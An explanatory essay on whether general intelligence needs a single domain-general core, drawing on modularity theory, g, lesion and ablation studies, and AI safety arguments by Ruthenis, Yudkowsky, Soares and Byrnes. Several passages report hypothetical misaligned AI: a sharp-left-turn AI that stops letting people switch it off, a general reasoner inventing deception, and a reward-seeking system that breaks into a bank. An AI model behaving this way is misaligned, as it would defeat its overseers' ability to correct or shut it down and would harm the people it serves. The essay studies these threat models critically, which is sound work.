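# Does general intelligence need a domain-general core, and what would the answer mean for AI agency?

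## The question and the terms needed to ask it

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including kinds the solver has never met. Adult humans have it to some degree, and AI developers are trying to build it. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what a mind must contain to have it. A common intuition is that combining specialised programs, such as chess engines, face recognisers and translators, would not produce it. On this view, even a thousand such programs could not run a company or plan an escape from a locked building, because they would lack whatever is needed to notice that a situation is new, work out a response and carry it out.

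*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI safety, defends a strong form of this intuition. It argues that general intelligence is a definite component that a system either has or lacks, though the component may start out weak and seldom used. Another essay, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, describes the opposite idea, which it calls the ensemble hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, efficient general problem-solvers are narrow ones joined together, perhaps with the ability to create new narrow ones as problems arise.

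The dispute matters for AI because *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also claims that general reasoning is always reasoning toward some outcome. If so, any generally capable AI must pursue goals in some sense. Whether general ability requires goal pursuit is a separate question from whether it needs a core, and a person could consistently answer yes to either and no to the other.

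### Modules and central systems

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he treated modularity as a matter of degree and declined to define "module" strictly. A system is modular to the extent that it has most of nine features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains each feature.

A module has a narrow subject matter, such as faces or the grammar of sentences. It runs whether or not its owner wants it to, so an English speaker cannot hear English as just noise. It is fast, taking half a second or less. Its outputs are shallow, meaning that they take little computation and are not very specific, so vision might deliver "dog" or "chair" but not "proton". The rest of the mind can access the output but not the steps that produced it, so a listener gets the meaning of a sentence without being aware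 of the sound analysis involved. A module has its own fixed neural circuitry. It breaks down in its own way, as when brain damage removes the recognition of faces and little else. It also develops on its own timetable. In language, for example, single words come at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24.

The ninth feature, informational encapsulation, matters most. An encapsulated system uses only its present input and its own store of information, and cannot use information from the rest of the mind. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compares a module to a special-purpose computer with a private database, and illustrates encapsulation with the blink reflex. You may be certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, but you still blink if the friend's finger comes close enough and fast enough. Fodor thinks perception is encapsulated in the same way,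 though it involves far more inference than a reflex. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads look unequal even after the viewer has measured them.

Researchers disagree about how well human perception fits this description. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange, which suggests that the meaning of the sentence affects what they hear. A brain area that researchers once thought was reserved for faces also responds to cars and birds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, much of the evidence that beliefs alter perception has other explanations, such as effects on judgement or attention. For general intelligence, the relevant idea is that of a module as a part specialised for one kind of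 problem and largely closed to information held elsewhere, and a machine can have such parts whether or not a brain does.

Fodor made an exception for what he called central systems, which settle what a person believes and does. A chess player's move depends on the position, on guesses about the opponent, and on whether the player wants to win. A shopkeeper wondering whether a banknote is forged may draw on the feel of the paper, the customer's manner and last week's news. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays it out, Fodor's argument has two main premises. The first is that anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to any belief, as botany could in principle bear on astronomy. The second is that the choice between beliefs depends on properties of the whole set, such as simplicity, which no local part of it displays. Central systems therefore cannot be modules, because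 a module cannot use information from the rest of the mind.

Defenders of a wholly modular mind usually reply by loosening the definition of a module so that it may use some, but not all, outside information. Fodor later also objected that something must route each problem to the right module. The original argument persuasively shows that thinking must have wide access to information, but the intuition about the pile also requires that one component does the thinking. The argument does not show this, because many separate processes could read from the same store. Fodor expected thought to have no distinct location in the brain and therefore doubted that neuropsychology would ever learn much about it. That expectation looks less likely to be right since the discovery of the multiple-demand (MD) network, a set of brain regions that become more active in many kinds of demanding task.

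### What people mean by a core

The word "core" can mean at least three things: a component that every task uses, a learning rule that applies everywhere, or a statistical factor in test scores. Even a simple machine, such as one that plays chess, recognises faces and translates French, could easily have one of these without the others.

In one design, programmers write all three programs by hand and run them on a single processor. If the processor is removed, all three programs stop, so the box has a component that every task uses. It has no learning rule, since it never learns. It also has no statistical factor, because a factor summarises differences between individuals and every box built to this design gets the same scores.

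Suppose instead that each task has its own neural network on its own chip, and that all three networks are trained by gradient descent, a rule that repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. The networks share a learning rule, but destroying the chess chip would leave the translator unharmed. If the manufacturer rolls a die separately for each network to decide how long to train it, a box's skill at chess doesn't predict its skill at French, and again no general factor appears.

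In the last design, three firms write the programs by unrelated methods and put them on separate chips, but the manufacturer sells the boxes in price grades, with better versions of all three programs in the more expensive ones. If a thousand boxes of mixed grades were tested, the ones that play chess well would tend to translate well, and a statistician would find a strong general factor in the scores. That factor comes from the way the manufacturer grades the boxes, and nothing inside any box corresponds to it.

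An argument that moves from one of these meanings to another therefore needs an extra premise. For example, even if every patch of the brain's cortex runs the same learning algorithm, as some theorists suggest, it would not follow that any one patch takes part in all thinking. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes such a move when it likens the computing power available to its general component to people's differing levels of g. This treats a statistical factor as the size of a part, which may be correct, but the statistics cannot establish it.

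### Fluid intelligence and g

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems for which stored knowledge is of little help. The psychologist Raymond Cattell contrasted it with "crystallized" intelligence, which rests on learning, and called it "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations" (quoted in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*). Psychologists usually measure it with matrix puzzles, the best known of which are Raven's Progressive Matrices. A simple puzzle has four cells in a square. The top left cell holds a white circle with a small dot above it, and the top right cell holds a black circle with the same dot. The bottom left cell holds a white square with a dot above it, and the bottom right cell is empty. Going from left to right, only the shape's color changes, so the missing figure is a black square with a dot above it. Harder puzzles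 have nine cells and less obvious rules. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 17 rules, including one under which the third cell of a row keeps only the shapes that appear in exactly one of the other two.

Matrix puzzles are hard partly because the solver has to break them into parts. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, asked 115 children aged 6 to 10 to draw the missing figure in matrix puzzles. Some puzzles were ordinary, and others gave each feature its own small matrix. The children did better when the features were separated. In an earlier experiment of the same design, adults with low fluid intelligence made many errors on the combined puzzles, even when the task demanded little memory or speed, but most of these errors disappeared when the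 features were separated. If there is a domain-general core, breaking problems into solvable parts is a plausible candidate for its function.

The general factor, g, is a different sort of thing: a summary of how test scores go together across many people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however unlike the tests seem, as Charles Spearman discovered in 1904. According to Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, the psychologist John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 sets of test data and found positive correlations in all of them, with a general component accounting for around 40% of the differences between people. In the simplest model, a person's standardised score on a test is

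x = λg + e,

where g is the person's standing on the general factor, λ is the weight of that factor in the test, and e is everything else, from skill at that type of test to having a good day. The share of the differences due to g is λ². If that share is 0.4 for every test, λ is about 0.63 and any two tests correlate at about 0.4. Real scores have more structure than this, since memory tests, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of speed.

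The g factor is robust, in that the same people's g scores from two different batteries of tests agree closely. What produces it remains unknown, as Deary and colleagues say, and some of the rival explanations involve no common component. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* frames the choice as whether g causes test performance or results from it. A population of identical people would show no g, even if they were all brilliant.

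### Reaching goals and having them

Coherent agency means acting toward the same outcome across situations and over time, and changing the means when circumstances change. A traveller is a coherent agent with respect to arriving if they take the train when they find the road flooded, and set off again the next morning after missing the last connection. Following a list of directions, even a good one, is not enough to make someone a coherent agent.

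A system can be able to reach goals without having lasting goals of its own. A route planner can find a way to any address, but it has no lasting goal of getting anywhere. A salmon heads for its home river for weeks and gets round obstacles on the way, but it cannot be given a different goal. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* insists on goal-directedness but accepts this distinction. It holds that general reasoning must take some objective as an input each time it runs, but that the objective need not be fixed and could be almost anything. Fodor's chess player also reasons from whatever the player wants at the time, and Fodor's account of central systems does not settle whether those wants will last.

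In an AI system, the two can be in different parts. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Developers often run one inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies memory, tools and repeated calls. The scaffold may store the objective in a text file and add it to the model's input at each step. The combination can then pursue a goal for days even if the model retains nothing between calls. So anyone presenting evidence that an AI system has a lasting goal also has to say which part of the system keeps it.

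### What imaging, lesions and ablation can show

Brain imaging records which regions become more active during a task, but as *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition* points out, it cannot distinguish the regions the task requires from those that are merely active at the same time. A computer's activity light, for example, flickers during every kind of work, but the computer works just as well with the light disconnected. Imaging studies of intelligence have a further weakness, because researchers can interpret either more or less activity in cleverer people as evidence of a region's role in intelligence. They can attribute more activity to better recruitment of the region and less activity to more efficient use of it.

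In a lesion study, researchers infer what a brain region does from what patients with damage there can no longer do. This evidence is causal but limited. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that such a study can show that damage to a region is sufficient to impair an ability, but that damage elsewhere might impair it too. Most human lesion studies also rely on strokes, which follow the blood vessels, so neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together and the resulting maps of brain function can mislead.

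A dissociation occurs when damage in one place removes ability A and spares ability B, though B may be spared only because it is easier. *Methods matter* describes a double dissociation, in which damage in a second place also removes B and spares A. This is good evidence that A and B rely on different parts, but weaker evidence against a core than it may look, because A and B could also share a part. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about method, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She traces display faults to the video card and other faults to the disks and USB ports. All her findings are sound, but none is evidence against a central processor that all those functions use.

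Ablation applies the same reasoning to artificial networks: researchers switch off or replace chosen units and see which abilities suffer. Unlike with patients, they can place the damage exactly, undo it, and repeat the experiment on identical copies, but the results are still hard to interpret. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes the removal of single transistors from a processor that ran several video games. Some removals stopped only one game, but the transistors involved carry out simple operations such as addition and have no special connection with any game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, though other parts may have compensated for the loss. Removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game, but a part can be necessary for every task without doing anything like reasoning, as a power supply is. Evidence for a domain-general core should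 therefore show that damage impairs the solving of new problems of every kind while leaving simpler or well-practised abilities comparatively intact.

There are four main views of general ability here. The first is that it is a single capacity for pursuing goals. The second is that many specialised parts are enough to produce it, and the third is that those parts also need a shared control network. The fourth is that a collection of AI services can be general without being an agent. Evidence on five questions can help us choose between these views: whether damage to the multiple-demand (MD) network lowers reasoning ability, whether people can lose purposeful action but keep their intelligence, what the general factor in test scores reflects, whether ablation reveals a core in language models, and how coherently AI systems had pursued goals by December 2026.

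## The view that general intelligence is one capacity that pursues goals

Some AI safety researchers hold that the ability to solve problems of every kind is a single capacity that works by reasoning toward goals. They infer that nobody could build an AI that can invent new science but not scheme. Thane Ruthenis defended this position in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), where "alignment" means getting an AI to want what its makers intend. Ruthenis hoped to explain why Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth expect alignment to be so hard, but was not speaking for them and warned that they disagree with parts of the framing.

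### All or nothing

Ruthenis claims that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and offers two analogies to make this sound less odd. One is with Turing-completeness, a property of computing systems, where a small difference in design makes a difference in kind. A device with a fixed number of internal states, such as a turnstile, cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long string match up. With the right rules and an unlimited paper tape to write on and reread, it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

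The other analogy is with probability theory. A few reasonable requirements for reasoning lead only to the laws of probability, and anyone who breaks those laws can be led to accept bets that are sure to lose money. For example, someone who thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that a dry day is also 60% likely should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. That person will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Ruthenis concludes that some abilities may have only one correct form.

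The analogies show at most that intelligence could be like this. Ruthenis's argument that it is starts with people, who seem able to think about anything. They do it by grouping things, treating a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. The group follows different rules from its parts, but people learn those rules too. Some systems are too complicated to hold in the head, but Ruthenis regards that as a limit on how much people can keep in mind at once, which pen and paper can ease. Ruthenis argues that any general agent would also need this ability, because the world is much bigger than its mind. It must work with summaries and cannot know in advance what kinds of object the next one will contain, so an agent with a fixed list of kinds would eventually get stuck.

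A commenter on the essay, cfoster0, accepted that there might be a sharp threshold but argued that it would be very low. Even Rule 110 is Turing-complete, and it is just a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Becoming Turing-complete changes little by itself, because programmers still have to find a useful program for the system to run, and that is nearly all the work. If minds are similar, the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed the threshold, and whatever people learn about today's systems may well apply to later ones.

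Ruthenis replied that general intelligence requires both Turing-completeness and a planning procedure that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. Someone who had forgotten everything about noughts and crosses, and was then told the rules and given an hour to think, would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing even an imaginary game. Animals, according to Ruthenis, learn what a new fruit is and whether it is good by eating it, and cannot work out whether it is good from a description of what it is.

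In cfoster0's view, computer scientists have long had fully general planners and have gained little from them. AIXI, a theoretical design, plans with every computable model of its surroundings, but practical approximations to it have not outperformed other methods in the way Ruthenis's theory would suggest. Many animals also form abstractions and plan with them, but they lack language, which lets people inherit the concepts of earlier generations. Ruthenis answered that language depends on the general capacity. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter, but cfoster0's explanation needs one fewer component.

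It is also unclear whether people meet the definition. One commenter who tried to apply it kept switching between doubting that humans have general intelligence and believing that most animals and language models have it. A true Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, which people lack. Another commenter pointed out that deliberate thought can reliably follow a program for only tens of steps. If pen and paper make up for this limit in people, a text file should do the same for a machine, and many more systems would then qualify.

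Ruthenis's best evidence that humans are fully general is that they can explain the behaviour of every animal they study. If human minds were a collection of special tricks, like other animals' minds, we should expect an octopus, for example, to sometimes succeed in ways nobody could understand. But people might not notice what they can't understand. Much of the world also baffled people until generations of scientists had worked on it, which fits cfoster0's account at least as well as Ruthenis's.

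The analogy with Turing-completeness gives some reason to expect a threshold for general intelligence, but little reason to expect that crossing it would transform a system. One commenter agreed with Ruthenis that universality is all-or-nothing but still expected no jump in ability, because the things that produce it, such as the complexity and generality of a system's learned rules of thumb, would grow gradually.

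### Why goals are supposed to come with it

Ruthenis describes general intelligence in several ways and argues that each involves a goal. A mind that generates rules of thumb for a new situation must know what the rules are for, and one that searches its own knowledge must be looking for something that meets a condition. Running the general component without an objective would be like running a search without a query. On this view, engineers could not remove goal-directedness and keep the rest of the component, because goal-directedness is part of what the component does.

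This matters for AI safety because, on this view, it makes little sense to ask for an AI that is brilliant only in one safe subject, such as mathematics. Ruthenis argues that inventing a new field of mathematics requires a system to master objects unlike any it has encountered, and that it could use the same machinery to invent a deception. Removing the system's existing knowledge of deception would not help for long, since a general reasoner could work it out again.

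Ruthenis accepts that a system can need an objective for each task without having a lasting one. Suppose a general reasoner receives a thousand requests in a day, including a proof, a design for a cheaper bridge and a wedding poem. Each request supplies the objective that Ruthenis requires, and the reasoner drops it when the answer is finished. Such a system would have no reason to resist being switched off after its last answer. An instruction to run a company for ten years does contain a lasting goal, and a system that carried it out well would have to protect its ability to continue, but that goal lasts because of the request. The argument shows that a general reasoner could serve almost any goal, which is worrying in itself, but leaves open whether it would have one of its own.

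Ruthenis offers a partial answer from human behaviour. People do not want to keep switching back and forth between careers or spouses. They try to work out what they want and pursue it for years, even overruling strong impulses. A general component in an AI might likewise examine the impulses that training gave it and turn them into settled aims that nobody could predict from those impulses. A commenter objected that people are bad at this kind of consistency and that it may owe more to culture than to the brain's design. Even if Ruthenis is right about people, they have hunger, affection and fear to reflect on. The claim that general reasoning produces lasting goals in a system with nothing similar needs separate support.

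### Language models as trees of ready-made modules

Ruthenis wrote soon after the release of GPT-4, a language model that could write programs, discuss philosophy and pass examinations. If general intelligence is all-or-nothing and GPT-4 lacked it, these abilities had to come from something else.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* begins its explanation with an example. A model is told that a variable with a nonsense name equals −1, and is asked for 3 plus that variable. It answers 2, though it has almost certainly never seen the name before. Ruthenis suggests that the model contains a ready-made module for such sums, with a blank for the variable's name. On this account, the modules form a tree. The module for sums sits below a more abstract one for solving equations, which has blanks for the type of equation, and that module sits below one for mathematical reasoning in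 general. Other branches deal with physics, philosophy or literary analysis. When the model receives a prompt, it selects the modules that apply and fills in the blanks.

A tree like this can respond sensibly to a very wide range of prompts, but only in ways that training prepared it for. Gradient descent built the modules, and the finished model cannot build more. In psychologists' terms, Ruthenis thinks language models have a vast amount of crystallized intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

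This account is hard to test. If a model learns a new board game, the game may just resemble several it already knows. A model that founded a new science would settle the question, but Ruthenis thinks such a model would already be too dangerous to examine. In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis proposed an intermediate test. Researchers would train a model on everything written up to a certain date, choose an obscure branch of mathematics, and lead the model through the discoveries made there since. Each step would be small, but the model couldn't cover the whole distance in one leap, so it would have to form new concepts and keep using them.

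At the time, Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 was a weak general intelligence at under 2%. One reason was that language models' ideas seemed stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs, an observation that no longer holds. A commenter predicted instead that good tests would find a modest but steadily rising amount of fluid intelligence in language models. cfoster0 saw a familiar pattern, since people had once thought that logic, planning, strategic games and language each needed a core of generality, before engineers found ways to do without one.

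Ruthenis concedes that a large enough tree might eventually handle every kind of problem, which comes close to the ensemble hypothesis. Ruthenis objects mainly that growing such a tree would take a prohibitive amount of resources. But if modules can approach full generality given enough resources, then systems with and without a core differ partly in how many resources they need, and an outside observer may see no sharp difference between them.

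A core that starts out weak might give way to ingrained habits, much as deliberate thought in people often gives way to instinct. Humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built cities. Researchers who studied an AI while its core was still weak would mostly be studying its modules. Their safety methods might work well at first but fail once the core became strong enough to take over.

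One commenter found it reassuring that a core could first appear in a system less capable than a human, because researchers could then experiment on that system and learn from their mistakes. Ruthenis replied that they probably wouldn't recognise the core, since a weak one looks from the outside like a slightly better set of modules. The developers would therefore go on training the system until it was much more capable than they were. To catch the core in time, they would need tools for reading a network's internal workings, which nobody had.

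The danger would be greater under what Ruthenis calls an agency overhang. Developers had given language models huge amounts of knowledge and computing power but little training in pursuing goals. If they then found a way to encourage general reasoning even slightly, the new core would have all those resources at once, and the weak stage might last only a few training steps. This worry is coherent, but it depends on the models having no core to begin with. It also weakens as developers train models to pursue goals, because any unused potential can then emerge gradually.

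### Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, defines general intelligence as whatever lets humans learn and design things that chimpanzees cannot. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have no instinct for either, but can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb inside. Chimpanzees cannot, although their brains are about a third the size of ours and they share most of our DNA.

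The definition does not specify what the difference consists of. It might be new procedures, improvements to old ones, larger brains and other resources, and Yudkowsky does not say how many such things there are. They need not form a single component, but they must help with sub-problems that very different tasks share. Steering a ship and forging a sword would have seemed to an ancient Greek to need unrelated skills. We now know that both involve correcting one's movements from moment to moment, and that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, helps with this. Yudkowsky expects more discoveries of this kind, and infers that people tend to underestimate how much their abilities have in common.

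On this account, humans are more general than chimpanzees but not fully general. We learn to walk much more easily than we learn calculus, and a machine that could rewrite its own procedures might be more general than we are. This view is easier to defend than Ruthenis's claim that humans can understand anything, and it avoids the objection that no finite mind meets the definition. But it gives up much of the reason for expecting generality to be all-or-nothing. Ruthenis thinks the disagreement is mostly about words, since a mind can have a fully general component and still be unable to change some of its own parts. The limits would then belong to the rest of the mind.

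Yudkowsky connects general intelligence to goals through planning that draws on many subjects. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves that led to a win, but it could consider only moves on the board. A general AI with the same aim might learn that its opponent is a person, that people play worse when they are tired, and that a phone call at night can wake them. A planner that understands more of the world has more ways to reach its goal, including ways that its makers never thought of.

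Yudkowsky treats how closely two abilities are connected as a factual question whose answer varies from case to case. An AI that can drive blue cars can also drive red ones, and preventing this would take extra work. Playing superhuman Go turned out not to require general intelligence, though some people had predicted it would. The disputed cases lie between these, such as an AI that is a superb engineer but understands little of human psychology. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that such abilities are closely connected, but they don't establish how closely.

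### Soares on the goal as a free parameter

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point become competent in subjects far from anything in their training, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks their abilities will carry over to the new subjects but their good behaviour won't.

Soares argues that this happens because good thinking has a simple underlying structure. People who divide apples, coins or land all end up using the same arithmetic. Similarly, an AI that trains on many different tasks should keep learning the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make useful plans. Soares compares this to a well into which systems slide from many starting points. But the well leaves open what the system is trying to achieve, and nothing comparable pulls the system's goals toward what the developers want.

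Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and the apes evolved a taste for food and sex as a result. Their descendants became intelligent enough to understand evolution, but they kept these tastes and invented condoms rather than trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Soares also imagines a company that trains an AI, in a variety of games, to let certain characters remove it from play, and concludes that the AI will let people switch it off. After the sharp left turn, the AI keeps its habits of accurate reasoning because they are still useful, but it loses its willingness to be switched off because that would interfere with nearly any goal it might have.

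Soares says he is summarising his view here more than arguing for it. The first commenter on the post points out a gap. The principles for thinking accurately, as scientists do, may differ from those for pursuing goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. If so, it is unclear why an AI would learn both at about the same time. Even if the two are the same at some deep level, they could be far apart in practice. Mass and energy are equivalent, but the industrial revolution gave people vast amounts of energy without enabling them to create matter in any useful quantity. An argument from deep structure therefore also needs some estimate of how far apart the two are in practice, and Soares does not provide one.

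He also assumes that the free parameter will have some value and keep it. In Ruthenis's account, objectives can change from one use of the general component to the next. Both writers place the source of the goal outside the capacity for reasoning, and neither describes that source in much detail.

### A core that is a learning rule

Another version of the single-capacity view is more specific about where goals come from. In this version, all human thinking shares a way of learning. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that every part of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, performs the same basic operation, and that the parts differ mainly in what they connect to. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes this idea, called cortical uniformity, as popular in the field.

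The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends it in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in 2026. Byrnes accepts that areas of cortex differ in their wiring and in the number and thickness of their layers, but regards these as different settings of one procedure. For example, the simpler, three-layered cortex changes gradually into the six-layered kind, and two unrelated algorithms could hardly blend like this and still work at every point in between.

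Byrnes adds that the cortex and several other structures, which make up more than 90% of the brain by volume, learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless to the animal until they have learned. Their learning procedure and large-scale wiring are innate, so they are not blank slates. One piece of evidence is that newborn babies' movements seem to depend mainly on the brainstem. Another is that an adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion very small cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify all their connections. If the connections are partly random, the brain can't use the cells' output until it has learned how.

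But Byrnes is most persuaded by how many other facts about the mind the hypothesis has helped to explain. This is weaker evidence for anyone who has not checked those explanations. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker take the opposite view, that evolution built many specialised abilities directly into the cortex.

If the whole cortex runs one rule, any patch of it should be able to learn a new job when its input changes. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* describes a famous experiment that seems to show this. Researchers redirected the developing visual pathway of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets later responded to light as something seen, not heard. But they saw less well than normal ferrets. Auditory cortex can evidently learn to handle visual signals to some extent, though it may also start with settings that suit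 sound.

Blind people provide another example, since their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille by touch. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* extends this to sighted adults who learned Braille. When magnetic pulses disrupted a visual region that normally responds to written words, the volunteers read Braille less accurately by touch. This is causal evidence that touch can use a "visual" area even in an adult who sees normally.

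It is less clear that the area has gained a new function. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, re-examine many of the classic studies of animals and patients and doubt that brain tissue takes on new functions after blindness, amputation or stroke. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes a strict test that some researchers propose. The region must receive a new input and process it locally in a new way, and the rest of the brain must use the result for a new purpose. Critics argue that the studies of blindness do not meet this test. Signals from touch may have reached the visual cortex all along, and become noticeable only when signals from the eyes are missing. A region that recognises words may also have always done so regardless of which sense they come from. These findings are compatible with cortical uniformity, but they fit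 a cortex with fairly fixed functions almost as well.

Cortical uniformity is also compatible with specialised parts in the adult brain. Byrnes compares the cortex to one neural network design that developers can train to produce text, images, music or robot movements. Damage to one part of the cortex could remove one ability and spare the rest, as damage to a network trained for chess would not affect a separate one trained for translation. Evidence of specialised regions therefore counts against a core that takes part in all thinking, but hardly at all against a common learning rule.

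Byrnes's account also places motivation and learning in different parts of the brain. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a much smaller Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. The Steering Subsystem contains innate reactions, such as a circuit in mice that detects a dark shape expanding overhead and connects directly to one that makes the animal run. The Steering Subsystem also sends signals that reward some thoughts and actions and discourage others. A squirrel and a person may have similar learning procedures, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the person's rewards social standing. Likewise, the same learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game provides its rewards.

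Byrnes holds that all motivation ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. A wish to get out of debt involves learned concepts that the brainstem does not represent, but it motivates a person only because of innate drives. Byrnes also mentions acquaintances he considers high-functioning sociopaths, who could plan skilfully and answer questions about right and wrong, but whose answers did not motivate them. A few acquaintances are weak evidence, but it is hard to dispute the general point that equally intelligent people can want very different things.

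The separation between intelligence and goals is not complete. Byrnes thinks that a learning system probably needs some drives to become intelligent at all. Without curiosity, it might never explore enough to learn much. It may also need a drive to attend to people and language, because curiosity alone might leave it finding patterns in the shapes of clouds forever. Once it understands the world, it can seek out information to serve its other aims, so its designers could perhaps turn off the innate curiosity. General intelligence would then depend on certain early motives, but the system's later goals would remain largely open.

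Jeff Hawkins, who has a similar two-part theory of the brain, holds that the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals of its own, and argues that a machine copy of it would be no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex, because it would not do anything useful without a steering system. Developers will attach some source of reward, and the easiest ones to write, such as a bank balance, are among the most dangerous. A system with that reward might earn money honestly while its abilities were limited, and later discover that it could break into the bank.

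## The view that many specialised parts suffice

Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker think that natural selection gave people many separate mental tools, or modules, each suited to a problem their ancestors met repeatedly. Fodor had limited modules to perception, language and movement, but the massive modularity hypothesis extends them to reasoning, planning and choice, which leaves little or no role for a domain-general core. The philosopher Peter Carruthers's *Moderately massive modularity* explains that the strongest versions of the hypothesis imply that general learning probably doesn't exist. The anthropologist Dan Sperber's *In Defense of massive modularity* (2001) presents a version he calls extremist, in which the whole mind consists of modules of all sizes, some no bigger than a single concept.

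This view defines modules more broadly than Fodor did. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban define a module as any mechanism that evolved to handle a certain kind of information in a certain way. It need not be fast or automatic, and it can draw on information from all over the mind, much as a search engine does one job but has access to the whole internet. Carruthers, in *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, agrees that modules need not be encapsulated.

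The looser definition makes the hypothesis more believable but less informative. Barrett and Kurzban count a device as specialised even if it applies a rule of logic to statements on any subject, because it accepts only statements of the form "if P, then Q". A domain-general core could qualify as a module on the same grounds. So a mind made up of specialised parts in this loose sense could still contain one component that people need for problems of every kind.

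### Why evolution might favour specialists

One argument for specialised parts is that a general learner with no idea where to look would take too long to decide what to do. Someone with only 1,000 beliefs could combine them into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, nearly all of them useless for choosing the next action. A mechanism with a narrow job can avoid this search because its design already contains information about which possibilities matter. Pinker (2005), in *So how does the mind work*, gives the example of people looking at a rock's size and shape to predict how it will bounce, but asking about a neighbour's opinions and wants to predict what the neighbour will do.

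The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a flaw in the argument from time. A system that must act in time cannot consult everything it knows, but it may still be able to consult any part of it. A general reasoner with good rules about where to look first would be fast enough. In the philosopher Richard Samuels's "library model", for example, the mind has specialised information about objects, people and so on, but processes all of it with general-purpose procedures. The argument therefore shows that a capable mind needs specialised knowledge or good shortcuts, but not that it needs specialised machinery.

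Another argument is that separate parts evolve more easily. Suppose a single mechanism helped our ancestors both find food and decide whom to trust. A mutation that made it better at finding food might make it worse at judging people, so natural selection would have trouble improving either ability. If separate mechanisms did the two jobs, selection could improve one without changing the other. Carruthers argues that any complex biological system, including the mind, has to evolve in roughly this way.

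However, traits often can't change independently. People have two lungs because of the same developmental process that makes the rest of the body symmetrical, so evolution could hardly change the number of lungs alone. The sizes of different brain areas also seem to be linked. Carruthers himself warns against expecting elegant, purpose-built machines, because evolution usually makes new mechanisms by connecting and adapting old ones. Parts that evolved this way may well overlap.

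Neither argument explains how people learn to read, which their distant ancestors never did. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, replies that most innate modules are learning mechanisms that produce further modules. A rat that feels sick after eating something will avoid that food afterwards. It may acquire a tiny new module for each food it learns to avoid, or it may have one module with a growing list. Sperber suggests that researchers could tell the difference by finding out whether damage can remove one aversion and spare the others. Reading depends on much the same site on the left side of the brain in everyone, though writing is far too recent for evolution to have built a module for it. Sperber thinks that learning turns this tissue, which was already somewhat specialised, into a module for reading.

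This brings massive modularity closer to Byrnes's theory, in which a general learning rule produces specialised parts. The two views still differ on whether the learning mechanisms are themselves specialised.

### Reasoning about cheats

The best-known evidence for specialised reasoning concerns social exchange, in which people provide a benefit on condition that they get something back. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Neurocognitive Adaptations Designed for Social Exchange*, quote Nisa, a !Kung woman who refused to share food with people who never shared theirs. Anyone who trades favours needs to notice cheats, and Cosmides and Tooby propose that people have a specialised mechanism for doing so.

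The experiments use a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Suppose four cards show X, B, 5 and 8. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an X has a 5 on its back. To check the rule, you need to turn over the X and the 8, because only those cards could pair an X with a number other than 5. Most people overlook the 8. They do much better when the task is to catch someone who has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement for it, even when the logic is the same.

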